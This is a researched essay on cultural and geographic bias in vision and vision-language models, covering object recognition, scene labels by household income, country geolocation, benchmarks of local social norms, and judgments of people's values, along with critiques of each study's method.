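Suppose a family cooks on a fire between three stones in a dark kitchen. The photographer labels the picture "stove", but a model answers "rubble". All three explanations are plausible, but they predict different results if a researcher changes one thing at a time.

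| Change | Hard photograph | Unfamiliar form | Bad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the fire in good light, with nothing in the way | right | wrong | wrong |
| Photograph a gas cooker in the same dark kitchen | wrong | right | right |
| Accept "cooking fire" as an answer | wrong | wrong | right |

The last row matters because good lighting alone can't show whether an error comes from an unfamiliar form or a bad label. If the model answers "cooking fire" when that answer is available, it recognized the object all along. If it still answers "rubble" in good light, it probably learned too little about such fires.

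The evidence on stoves suggests that form and wording both matter. In GeoDE's well-lit pictures, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP recognized 95% of stoves from the Americas but 67% of those from East Asia, even though the instructions left out wood and charcoal fires. The stoves still varied in form, and those with one or two burners came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia. The evidence on wording comes from the function prompts in *Atlas*. The effect of the photograph itself is the hardest to estimate, because nobody seems to have photographed the same hearth in good and bad light.

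### What more such photographs might change

Even when a dark room causes an error, the training data may be partly responsible. A model that had seen thousands of dim, crowded kitchens might learn to recognize a pot from its rim or from the fire beneath it. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report that training on Dollar Street improved classification by as much as 65%, though such a gain could also come from learning the collection's unusual labels.

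There must be a limit to what training can fix, since a model can't learn to recognise an object that the photograph doesn't show. One way to find the limit would be to show people the pictures without their labels. If people from similar homes recognise an object, the photograph contains enough information, and a model could in principle learn to use it. The annotators in the 2023 study already knew the label, so their marks don't show whether they could have recognised the object without it.

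Their marks also cover only the test pictures. To link the errors to skewed data, researchers would need to know how often dark kitchens, straw mats and cooking fires appear in the training set. Gustafson and colleagues checked whether models were more accurate on classes with more training pictures in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and found only weak correlations (0.10 to 0.22). But thousands of pictures of toilet paper may show only white rolls, so counting the pictures in each class can miss the skew that matters here.

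Another difficulty is that a picture of a poor home may show a dark room, a rough floor and an improvised stove all at once. Even with perfect annotations, any of these features or their combination could cause a model to fail on the picture. The researchers say that their analysis is not causal.

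## Tests of scene interpretation

A model can name every object in a photograph and still misread the scene. Labels like "kitchen", "market" and "wedding" describe a whole picture, and often no single object determines which one applies. The model has to combine many cues, and how it interprets each one depends on the places shown in its training images. Which label is correct is still a question of fact, unlike whether a street looks safe or someone's conduct is acceptable.

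Suppose a picture shows a bucket on a tiled floor with no toilet in view, and the room is either a bathroom or a kitchen. A person could start from even odds and multiply them by a factor for each cue. Someone from a town where people wash from buckets might consider a bucket four times as likely in a bathroom as in a kitchen. The missing toilet might halve the odds, giving 4 × 0.5 = 2, or 2 to 1 in favor of a bathroom. Someone who has mostly seen buckets next to kitchen mops might use 0.5 for the bucket instead of 4, giving 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 4 to 1 in favor of a kitchen. The two people reach different conclusions even though both recognized the bucket. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but learning from one kind of home can affect them in a similar way.

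### Rooms in rich and poor homes

In 2024, Greene and colleagues tested scene recognition on 1,193 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. They first tested six older classifiers trained on Places, a collection of web pictures, to recognize 365 kinds of scene. One of them, ResNet-50, included the correct scene in its top five predictions for 62% of the Dollar Street pictures, compared with 85% of the standard Places test pictures.

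This drop doesn't measure bias on its own. The Places test pictures come from the same sort of web search as the training pictures, so a classifier might do worse on Dollar Street even if all its homes were rich. Comparing the homes with each other is more informative. Greene and colleagues did this with a statistical model of roughly the following form, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer:

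log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(family income) + c(development level) + adjustments for the picture and the classifier

The development level is one of four categories of the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and average income. The number *b* measures how accuracy changes with family income among countries at the same level. The term *c* measures how accuracy differs between levels for families with the same income.

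The older classifiers' accuracy clearly rose with family income. The researchers conclude that the country's development also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker because the trend test they cite doesn't adjust for income.

The study also covered GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model now about three years old. The researchers asked it for a single category label for each place, and some of its answers were vague, such as "room" or "dwelling".

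| Country's HDI level | Correct (%) | Vague (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 37 |
| Medium | 56 | 34 |
| High | 79 | 15 |
| Very high | 91 | 5 |

Once the statistical model included family income, the country's HDI level made no significant difference to GPT-4V's accuracy. This suggests household circumstances matter more than the country. But Dollar Street has few rich homes in the poorest countries, so the test could have missed a modest effect of country.

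The vague answers may account for much of the gap. The paper doesn't make clear how the researchers scored them. If they all counted as wrong, 68% of GPT-4V's specific answers were right for pictures from low-HDI countries (43 of 63 per hundred pictures), and 96% for those from very-high-HDI countries (91 of 95). The gap among specific answers would then be 28 points, compared with 48 among all answers. Greene and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V may have answered vaguely because it was unsure, or because OpenAI had steered it away from labels that could offend. "Room" may also be the best answer for a picture of a room where a family cooks, eats and sleeps.

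Some labels were insulting. The researchers picked out nine Places categories, including "slum", "jail cell" and "junkyard", that are inappropriate for anyone's home. At least one of them appeared in the older classifiers' top five guesses for 27% of the pictures, and more often for poorer families. A classifier has to give five guesses, though, so some of these may have had very low scores. GPT-4V gave such a label to 3% of pictures from low-HDI countries and to none from very-high-HDI countries.

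Greene and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from the rental site Airbnb. On 887 pictures from 12 countries, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 79% at the lowest HDI level to 82% at the highest, a difference that chance could explain. Hosts choose and tidy rooms to attract travelers, so their pictures probably look more alike around the world than Dollar Street's do.

Within the United States, GPT-4V's accuracy on Airbnb pictures ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones. This result is hard to weigh because it covers only seven counties and the published confidence interval is misprinted, with its upper limit below its lower limit.

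### Western and East Asian images

A vision-language model also learns from text, which can affect how it interprets a picture. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, compared models on Western and East Asian material in three tasks:

- **Objects:** The model names the object in a Dollar Street picture.
- **Questions:** The model answers a multiple-choice question about a photograph, such as which food it shows.
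- **Art:** The model names the emotion that a work of art evokes. Most of the art is Western in both halves of this test, and the difference lies in whether English or Chinese speakers supplied the correct answer.

The researchers define bias as the score on the Western half divided by the score on the East Asian half, so 1 means equal performance. Nearly all the existing models they tested had a ratio above 1 on every task. For English questions about objects, the ratios ranged from 1.10 to 1.15 on the broader set of countries. One version of LLaVA was right on 69.2% of the Western pictures and 60.2% of the East Asian ones.

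Asking in Chinese lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons, and a lower ratio wasn't always an improvement. Another version of LLaVA's ratio on objects fell from 1.15 to 0.90, but in Chinese it named only about 0.4% of them correctly in either half. Qwen-VL's ratio fell from 1.15 to 0.99, but its accuracy on the East Asian pictures also fell, from 57.7% in English to 49.7% in Chinese.

To find out why, Ananthram and colleagues trained their own models. They connected the same CLIP image encoder to two language models of the same size, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Llama 2's text was 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of the two languages. They trained both combined models on the same images. The table shows the bias ratios for art.

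| Language model | Language of the question | All art | Art on which the two groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | 2.20 | 3.45 |
| Llama 2 | Chinese | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | English | 1.98 | 2.71 |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | 1.16 | 1.23 |

Across all art, switching only the language model lowered the ratio by 0.22, and switching only the language of the question lowered it by 0.38. Doing both lowered it by 1.04, much more than the sum of the two. A question in Chinese therefore helps most when the model was trained on a lot of Chinese text. The researchers also decoded the models' internal states into words, and Llama 2's were almost all English, even when its output was Chinese.

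The last column needs a different interpretation because it covers works that one group found positive and the other negative. A single answer can't match both groups, so a ratio near 1 means the model's answers match each group about equally often. If someone asks in Chinese and wants a typical Chinese speaker's reaction, the ideal ratio would be below 1.

Questions about photographs are more relevant to interpreting scenes, because they have factual answers. Baichuan 2 lowered the ratio on these questions from 1.50 to 1.17 when they were in Chinese, but the paper reports no significant reduction when they were in English. The size of the ratio is also unreliable, because the Western and East Asian questions came from different benchmarks, and the Western photographs came from MS-COCO, a collection that supplied some of the training images.

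The improvement itself is better evidence because both models answered the same questions. Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 differ in other ways, including vocabulary size and possibly the subjects of their training text, but the mix of languages in that text is the most obvious explanation. If that explanation is right, part of the Western bias in interpreting pictures comes from text, and more balanced photographs alone would not remove that part. Adding Chinese captions for the same pictures gave no consistent benefit on the factual tasks.

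### Naming the country

Researchers can measure how familiar a model is with a place by showing it an image of a street and asking which country it is in. Streets everywhere have cars, shops and trees, so the model has to know how these differ between countries. Georgia Tech reports that in a test of GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, the best model located 90% of the images correctly, compared with 96% for a team of expert players of location-guessing games.

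In *AI Sees Your Location*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked university students to name the country in 100 Google Street View pictures. The students were right 9.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They could presumably tell a market from a bus station in most of the pictures, so a person can fail to name the country without misreading the scene.

Huang and colleagues tested four models on 600 pictures from 60 large cities. The summary of their paper reports that performance was 12.5% lower for less developed areas and 17.0% lower for sparsely populated ones. These are percentage points for naming the city, and they match the largest drops for any single model. The averages for all four models, in percent, look different:

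| Cities | City correct | Country correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 "developed" cities | 48.8 | 71.1 |
| 40 "developing" cities | 41.7 | 57.2 |
| 22 cities with over 10 million people | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| 38 smaller cities | 38.5 | 56.1 |

For naming the country, which is the better measure here, the average gaps are 13.9 points by development and 14.3 by population.

The categories only roughly match their names. A city counts as developed if it ranks in the world's top 50 by number of millionaires, which favors big cities as well as rich ones. None of the cities is sparsely populated in the ordinary sense, because the team chose them from a list of the world's largest.

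*Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* (Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 168,000 images of urban and rural scenes from three collections. In the Street View collection, Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the best models, named the right country for 83.8% of urban scenes and 68.5% of rural ones. The gap between urban and rural scenes was about 27 percentage points for frames from YouTube videos, but only 6.5 for pictures from Mapillary, a site where people share street photographs.

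Country roads have fewer signs and buildings, so people would probably find them harder too, and the gap can't be attributed entirely to skewed training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three models, including Qwen3-VL-4B itself, to label which scenes were urban, and the labels differed noticeably for some of the collections. The study doesn't give results by country or income.

The language part of the model also matters here. The largest Qwen3-VL model in the test scored 67.3% on the Street View pictures, while the mid-sized one scored 74.8%, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the two models' image encoders as the same.

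### Much-photographed countries

*VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of 60 cities, reports that models recognized India more easily than Australia, which a simple bias toward the West would not explain. The table shows how often, in percent, each model named the right country, for 100 pictures per country with three attempts at each.

| Country | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 | Average |
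|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.3 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 49.0 | 85.4 |
| India | 97.0 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 35.0 | 79.4 |
| Brazil | 94.7 | 96.0 | 71.0 | 19.0 | 70.2 |
| Australia | 88.0 | 91.0 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 65.0 |
| Russia | 86.0 | 60.3 | 76.7 | 12.0 | 58.8 |
| Nigeria | 81.3 | 77.7 | 38.3 | 30.3 | 56.9 |

All four models did better on India than on Australia, though the difference for Gemini was tiny. LLaVA often mistook Australian cities for American ones, which lowers Australia's average. Without LLaVA, that average rises to 85.6%, still well below India's 94.2%.

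Six countries are too few to establish a general pattern. In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Country211, a test set with the same number of photographs from each of 211 countries and territories. They tried open questions, multiple choice, several languages and deliberately difficult versions of the task. Accuracy varied significantly between countries, and they conclude that the models inherit biases from their training data and scale.

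India's high scores fit the audits of captions. Basu and colleagues found that how often a country appears is much more closely related to the total size of its economy than to its income per person, so India should be fairly familiar to models, and a small rich country could be less so. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), South America and Oceania were the hardest continents for every model, although most people in Oceania live in Australia, a rich Western country. Errors by most of the models trained only on images also clustered around the places with the most pictures in the dataset.

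The skew also appears within countries. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 131 of the 300 Nigerian pictures, though only 30 came from there. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found a similar lean toward core cities in South Korea.

A habit like this can make a country seem more familiar to a model than it is. Suppose a model answers "India" for 80 of 100 Indian pictures and for 60 of 100 Bangladeshi ones. Its accuracy on India is 80%, but only 80 of its 140 "India" answers (57%) are correct. Using an equal number of pictures from each country, as Country211 does, doesn't solve this problem. LLaVA's results may be an example, since LLaVA recognized Nigeria in 30.3% of the Nigerian pictures but named the right country for only 11.7% of pictures from the African cities in the 60-city test. Studies should report both how often a model recognizes each country and how often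 it is right when it names that country.

Some countries are also easier to identify because they look distinctive. In the Mapillary pictures, the best score was 76.8% for northern forest landscapes and 20.5% for tropical ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that dozens of similar-looking countries lie in the tropics, while only a few have northern forests. India may do well partly because its streets look unlike those of most other countries, whereas Australian suburbs resemble American ones. Researchers could separate the effect of distinctiveness from that of familiarity by comparing countries that look alike but appear in the training data at very different rates.

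The type of photograph also affects accuracy. GPT-4o named the right city for 36.7% of Street View pictures from Shanghai, but for 93.3% of pictures the researchers took there themselves. There were only ten pictures of each kind, so the exact figures mean little, but a gap this large suggests that comparisons between countries depend partly on which Street View pictures are available in each.

On average, the models still identify Western locations more accurately. In the 60-city test, they named the right country for 74.0% of pictures from Western Europe, North America and similar countries, 64.9% from Asia and the Pacific, 59.5% from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 47.6% from Africa. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy dropped sharply on African images and wrong guesses shifted toward richer countries. GPT-4o's errors don't fit that pattern neatly, since it placed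 5.6% of African pictures in Asia and only 2.9% in Europe or North America.

"Western bias" therefore describes the average fairly well but poorly predicts how models will do on individual countries. They are likely to do worst on small, poor countries, which have few pictures online and often resemble a better-known neighbor. Recognizing a country's streets also doesn't guarantee accuracy in all its homes. GPT-4o recognized India in 97% of street pictures from its ten largest cities, but such pictures show almost nothing of how people live indoors. In the 2019 object test by DeVries and colleagues, accuracy within India rose with household income.

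## Judgments of acceptable conduct, compared with local people's answers

A model may recognize a gift and the country where someone is giving it, but still be wrong about whether people there would find the gift rude. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests such judgments by comparing models' answers with those of local people in 16 countries, using pairs of pictures that differ in one detail.

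In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a ceramic plate decorated with koi carp. The gift is offensive if the plate shows four koi, because the Japanese word for four, *shi*, sounds like the word for death, but three koi have no particular meaning. To judge both plates correctly, a model has to count the fish, treat the number as relevant, and have learned that four is associated with death in Japan.

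### From a written norm to a pair of pictures

1. The team collected 7,463 statements of social norms from three text benchmarks. GPT-4o rewrote them and sorted them into things to do and things to avoid.
2. GPT-4o scored how clearly a single picture could show each norm, and the team kept norms with at least 7 points out of 10. This removed advice such as "remain humble".
3. For each remaining norm, GPT-4o described a scene that follows or breaks it, and a neutral scene with the same object.
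4. Google's image generator Imagen 3 turned the descriptions into pictures. For some pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash instead edited one detail of an existing picture, such as the color of an envelope. The team also searched DataComp for real photographs.
5. Three people from the country in question labeled each picture as appropriate, inappropriate or benign (neither meaningful nor offensive). In total, 212 annotators took part.

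The team kept a pair only if most of its annotators agreed on the labels, the two pictures had different labels, and both concerned the same norm. Annotators could also reject pictures that didn't match their descriptions. This left 3,272 of the 8,456 candidate pairs. About 65% of these are fully generated, 28% contain an edited picture, and 7% are real photographs.

### Scores compared with guessing

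Each model received one picture at a time, with a question that named the country and offered the three labels. The main measure is group accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model labels both pictures correctly. A model that guesses at random has a 1/3 chance of labeling each picture correctly, so it gets both right in 1/9 of pairs, or 11.1%. A model that gives every picture the same label scores zero.

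A better way to guess is to choose at random between "appropriate" and "benign" for each picture, since only 18% of the pictures are labeled inappropriate and 63.7% of the pairs consist of one appropriate and one benign picture. A model that did this would get a quarter of those pairs right, for a score of 0.637 × 0.25 = 15.9%.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest group accuracy of the 21 models, at 25.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 23.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. GPT-4o scored 16.3%, hardly better than random guessing. Google and OpenAI have newer models now, so these are not the best scores possible today.

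Group accuracy is a strict measure. Gemini scored 25.3%, but it would still have judged about 63% of individual pictures correctly if it got exactly one right in every pair it failed. Offensive conduct was the hardest to identify. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 17.9 out of 100 for inappropriate pictures and 58.8 for appropriate ones.

An earlier study of offensive gestures seems to show the opposite problem. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, found that GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive gestures it saw but cleared only 42% of the harmless ones. This is partly because three of the four answer options (hateful, offensive and rude) counted as offensive, so random answers would have flagged 75% of offensive gestures and cleared 25% of harmless ones.

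GPT-4o can also appear overcautious or careless depending on how a user phrases the request. When the researchers showed it gestures that are friendly in the United States and asked whether they were fine to use elsewhere, it answered wrongly 82.8% of the time. One example was crossing one's fingers to wish someone luck in Vietnam, where the gesture can be deeply offensive to women.

### Which countries are hardest

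On NormViz, group accuracy was lowest for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Of the 21 models, 17 did worse on Kenya than they did overall, 17 on India and 16 on Indonesia. Only three to six did worse on each of Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France. Yerukola and colleagues think imbalances in the training data are a likely reason.

The results fit this explanation only loosely, because the scores clearly don't follow each country's share of image datasets. Fifteen models also did worse than usual on the United States, the country that appears most often in the large caption audits, though that result is imprecise because it rests on 92 pairs. Egypt was among the easier countries, and India was one of the hardest, even though models are good at recognizing Indian streets.

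Scores may differ between countries partly because each country has its own set of norms, and some are harder to judge than others. A country could score low because its pairs depend on small details, even if models have learned a lot about its customs. Showing the same gifts and gestures for every country would make the comparison fairer.

### Seeing the detail and knowing the norm

A model could misjudge the plate with four koi because it miscounted the fish, or because it never learned that four is unlucky. A written description would correct the first error but not the second. Yerukola and colleagues therefore repeated the test with descriptions of the pictures. The table shows group accuracy in percent.

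| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of the top 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 22.7 | 25.3 | 18.5 |
| Picture and description | 37.8 | 32.7 | 27.5 |
| Description only | 45.3 | 40.8 | 32.4 |

GPT-5.2's score doubled when a description replaced the picture, so difficulty with the pictures must account for many of its errors. But even with the description, it failed on more than half of the pairs. The researchers conclude that reasoning about the norm is a bigger obstacle than seeing the detail.

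However, the descriptions give the model help that better vision would not. "A plate with four koi" mentions the number of fish and leaves out the tablecloth, which shows the model which details matter. GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions to show either a violation or a neutral scene, so their wording may contain hints. For both reasons, the test probably overstates how much improved vision alone would help. Yerukola and colleagues treat the results as generous upper bounds.

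A perfect score may also be impossible, because a picture's label needed the support of only two of its three annotators. If one annotator had dissented on every picture, a typical annotator would have agreed with the label two thirds of the time, and with both labels in a pair about 44% of the time. Real agreement was presumably higher, but some of the models' "errors" may be answers that a local person would also give.

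Other studies point to problems with using pictures. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), five models generally reasoned better about norms from written stories than from images. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how acceptable actions were in a given scene and recorded whether their rating depended on the text, the image or both. Models often described the image correctly, but their judgments didn't reflect it, so a model could mention all four koi and still judge the plate like any other gift.

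### Training on 64,000 synthetic pictures

Yerukola and colleagues also fine-tuned two models (trained the finished models further). They took norms from a collection of cultural statements found on the web, removed those that appeared in the test, and generated about 64,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of what each picture shows and how that relates to local norms.

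Group accuracy rose from 14.9% to 27.7% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 19.6% to 26.7% for the 8B version, putting both slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. The 4B model gained most in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa (15 to 25 points), but its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

It is less clear what the models learned. In a further experiment, the team trained them on the same norms that appear in the test. The 4B model then scored only 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after training on the same number of pictures of other norms. The 8B model scored 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. If the models had mainly lacked knowledge of these norms, the gains should have been much larger.

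The training may instead have taught the models how to answer. Its questions had the same format as the test, and the 4B model's F1 score rose from 41.3 to 62.6 for benign pictures but only from 59.7 to 60.5 for appropriate ones. Learning when to use the "benign" label would improve scores in every country. Or this kind of training may be too light to teach a model new facts, in which case the experiment shows little about what the models lacked.

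### Requests that break a norm only with the picture

*Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROSS, a benchmark built around requests for help from users who don't know that a norm applies. People are more likely to make such requests than to ask an assistant to classify a picture as appropriate or inappropriate. In one example from CROSS, the user wants a housewarming gift for a colleague in Iran who likes things made of glass, and asks where to buy the items in the picture. The picture shows wine glasses, and alcohol is illegal in Iran.

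CROSS has 321 original requests about shopping, meals and outdoor activities in 16 countries. Variations and translations bring the total to 1,284. GPT-4o graded each answer on four yes-or-no questions. The table shows the percentage of "yes" grades for English requests in the larger of the benchmark's two parts.

| Model | Recognizes the norm | Explains it | Complies with it | Gives helpful advice |
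|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 37.7 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7 | 19.3 | 46.5 | 43.8 |
| OpenAI o1 (high effort) | 30.1 | 7.1 | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.1 | 2.9 | 28.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | 2.1 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.9 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 9.4 |

The paper's summary gives 37.73% as the best score for compliance, but the detailed results list it as the score for explaining the norm. The compliance scores are also hard to interpret, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B complied as often as GPT-4o even though it almost never recognized the norm. Qiu and colleagues found that the Qwen model often failed to identify the objects in the picture, so it made no specific suggestion that could break a norm.

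Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized fewer norms when the request was in the local language (50.4%) than in English. It did best on Saudi Arabia, Japan and Nigeria, and worst on Mexico, France and Indonesia. As with NormViz, the ranking of countries doesn't match their wealth or how often they appear in image datasets.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 1,100 text-only examples of culturally careful answers. The share of norms it recognized rose from 20.3% to 80.4%, and its compliance rose from 25.6% to 80.8%. Examples from countries outside the benchmark also produced large gains. This suggests that GPT-4o could already identify many of the objects and had already learned many of the norms, but didn't mention them when a user only asked where to shop, a problem that more pictures from Iran would do little to correct.

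The same training lowered GPT-4o's score on MMMU, a general test of understanding images, from 68.9% to 63.3%. Another method, which trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones, lowered the MMMU score by about one point but raised recognition of norms only to 46.2%. Neither method helped two small open models, InternVL2.5-4B and 8B, very much.

GPT-4o's gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o wrote the training answers to satisfy the same four criteria that it later used for grading. Human graders who checked 100 of its grades mostly agreed with them, but the answers they checked apparently came from models without the extra training. Every request in CROSS involves a violation, so a model that learned to warn people about customs at every opportunity could do well, even if it also objected to acceptable things such as ordinary drinking glasses.

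### When two groups of people disagree

NormViz and CROSS treat one answer per country as correct. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead studies pictures on which Americans and Chinese people disagree. For example, many Americans associate convenience store food with low quality, while many Chinese people associate it with fresh, reliable meals. Five raters from each country scored 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5 on questions such as how good something looks. Half the pictures show American scenes and half show Chinese ones.

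People within each group mostly agreed with one another, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, rated the same pictures. The table shows how far the models' ratings were from each group's, on average.

| Pictures | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American scenes | 0.87 | 1.10 |
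| Chinese scenes | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese scenes, both the American and the Chinese models were much closer to the Chinese raters than to the American raters. Models trained mostly on Western data should have been closer to the American raters if they judged by Western taste. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

The main reason seems to be that the models rarely gave low ratings. Scores of 1 or 2 made up 6% to 16% of each model's ratings. On the 213 pictures that the American raters scored at 2 or below, the models did so at most 24% of the time. If American raters give a dish a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4, a model that gives almost everything a 4 will agree with the Chinese raters, even if it has learned nothing about Chinese food. The published averages imply that American raters gave the higher scores on American scenes, where the models' ratings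 were closer to theirs.

Lee and colleagues argue that the models also separately lean toward Chinese norms on Chinese scenes. When told to answer as a typical American, five of the six models still rated Chinese scenes more like the Chinese raters did. But these instructions only slightly increased the number of low ratings, so the remaining lean could also come from the models' tendency to give high ratings. Testing the models on Chinese scenes that Chinese raters dislike and Americans like would help distinguish the two explanations.

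The comparison relies on a small group of human raters, who were 24 to 30 years old, knew both cultures well and joined through university social media groups. A check with 60 real photographs gave similar but weaker results. The firmest finding is that the models seldom give low scores. This matters in practice because developers use models as judges to rank other models and to produce training data.

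### Can a few annotators speak for a country?

Most NormViz pictures are synthetic, so the results might not apply to real photographs, which seem to be harder. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 58.4 on generated pictures, 52.6 on edited pairs and 37.0 on real photographs. It may also have benefited because Google's own systems generated and edited the test pictures. It scored well above GPT-5.2 on generated pictures (58.4 compared with 47.0) but slightly below it on real ones (37.0 compared with 40.5), although there are only about 240 real pairs.

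Using countries to stand in for cultures is a more serious limitation. NormViz had about 13 annotators per country, all from the online survey platform Prolific, and three of them decided each label. Three people can't represent the religions, regions and generations of India or Nigeria, and people who take online surveys are probably younger and more urban than average. *Mind the Gesture* grouped its annotators by world region. They came from 51 countries but judged gestures in 85, so at least 34 of those countries had no local annotator.

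The two studies also handle disagreement differently. NormViz follows the majority and drops pairs without one. *Mind the Gesture* counts a gesture as offensive if at least three of five annotators object to it, or if even one calls it hateful. A gesture that one annotator calls hateful and four consider harmless therefore counts as offensive, although a majority vote would count it as harmless. An advertiser who wants to avoid insulting a minority may prefer this rule, while a researcher who wants to describe common opinion would prefer a majority vote.

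Neither rule can show whether people support a norm. *Mind the Gesture* asked annotators whether others might take offense, not whether they were offended themselves. People can agree that their neighbors disapprove of certain clothes but disagree strongly about whether the neighbors are right. Keeping only pairs with a clear majority makes NormViz a fairer test of knowledge, but it leaves out many of the cases where a wrong or one-sided answer could do the most harm.

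### Following local norms, reporting them or applying others

Suppose a tourist uploads a photo of herself in beachwear and asks whether the outfit is suitable for sightseeing in a country with strict dress customs. An assistant could follow the local norm and tell her to cover up. It could tell her that many people there would disapprove and let her decide. Or it could apply its own standard, such as that adults may wear what they like, and tell her the outfit is fine.

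The case for following local norms is that visitors usually want to avoid giving offense, and that some norms are also laws, such as traffic rules and Iran's restrictions on alcohol. A model without local guidance may also fall back on American customs, as GPT-4o did with gestures. CROSS reflects this position in its scoring by giving the compliance point only to answers that respect the norm. Critics can reply that a norm often reflects the views of whoever has the most power, so a model that always defers to it would side with the majority against women, religious minorities or young people who are trying to change it.

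A model can report a norm without judging whether it is right, so the tourist learns what to expect and decides for herself. NormViz fits this position best because its question is about a country's norms, not about what the model should do. However, the model still has to specify whose norm it is. "Older people in rural areas may object" is more useful than "this is offensive here", but current benchmarks score both answers the same. Constant warnings about customs can also be patronizing, especially to users who live in the country.

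The argument for applying some standards everywhere is strongest when a local norm harms people. Few people would want a model to help persecute a minority because local opinion approves. It is difficult to decide which standards qualify and who chooses them. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI warns that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

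OpenAI's policy combines the three positions. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises systems that reflect local laws, norms and values. It allows local versions to change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and it rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance in every country. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, adds that in products such as ChatGPT, adaptation to local preferences must not override any principle above the level of a "guideline", except for legal compliance. How the policy would apply to the tourist's question depends on whether clothing advice counts as tone, fact or values.

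Reporting the norm and who holds it seems the best default for an assistant that talks to a user, because the user can then choose whether to follow it. This doesn't work for a system that has to produce a single decision, such as a filter that removes offensive pictures or a model that scores other models' answers. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing how well such a system's judgments match those of each group of people. That would show users whose norms the system follows, though it wouldn't settle whose norms should count.

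## Judgments about people and places

Local people can check a model's answer about whether a gift would cause offense. But models also answer questions about a stranger's moral values or the safety of a street, which a photograph may not show. Researchers have compared these answers with surveys and volunteers' ratings. Some researchers also changed the words while keeping the picture fixed, or removed the picture, which helps show whether an uneven judgment comes from images or language.

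### One person in three homes

In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) asked models what values the person in a picture holds. The dataset places the same synthetic person in places of worship, in eight countries, and in low-, middle- and high-income homes from Dollar Street. Because the person stays the same, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the setting.

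Six open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and three other sizes of one of them, gave 4.8 million responses. The models had to list the person's moral, ethical or political values "based on the depicted socioeconomic context" or on the religious or national context. GPT-5.4 sorted the values into the six "moral foundations" of a social psychology theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

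The team compared the results with the World Values Survey, which covers 97,220 people in 66 countries, and with a moral foundations questionnaire answered by 5,312 people in 22 countries. The survey wasn't designed around moral foundations, so the team used three language models to match its questions to the foundations. The two sources agreed well on authority, loyalty and sanctity in the 15 countries they both cover, and the team dropped the other foundations.

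The main finding concerns authority, which includes respect for tradition, leaders and social order. For one young man in a poor home, Google's Gemma 3 listed values such as compassion, justice and solidarity, none of which counts as authority. For the same man in a rich home, it listed responsibility, tradition, respect and discretion, all of which count as authority values. The table shows the average share of authority values in three models' lists, next to the survey's score for people in each income group. The survey scores are negative because of how the team coded the questions, and a score closer to zero means more support for authority.

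| Income | Survey score | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-VL | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.65 | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Middle | −0.68 | 19% | 22% | 11% |
| High | −0.65 | 18% | 22% | 10% |

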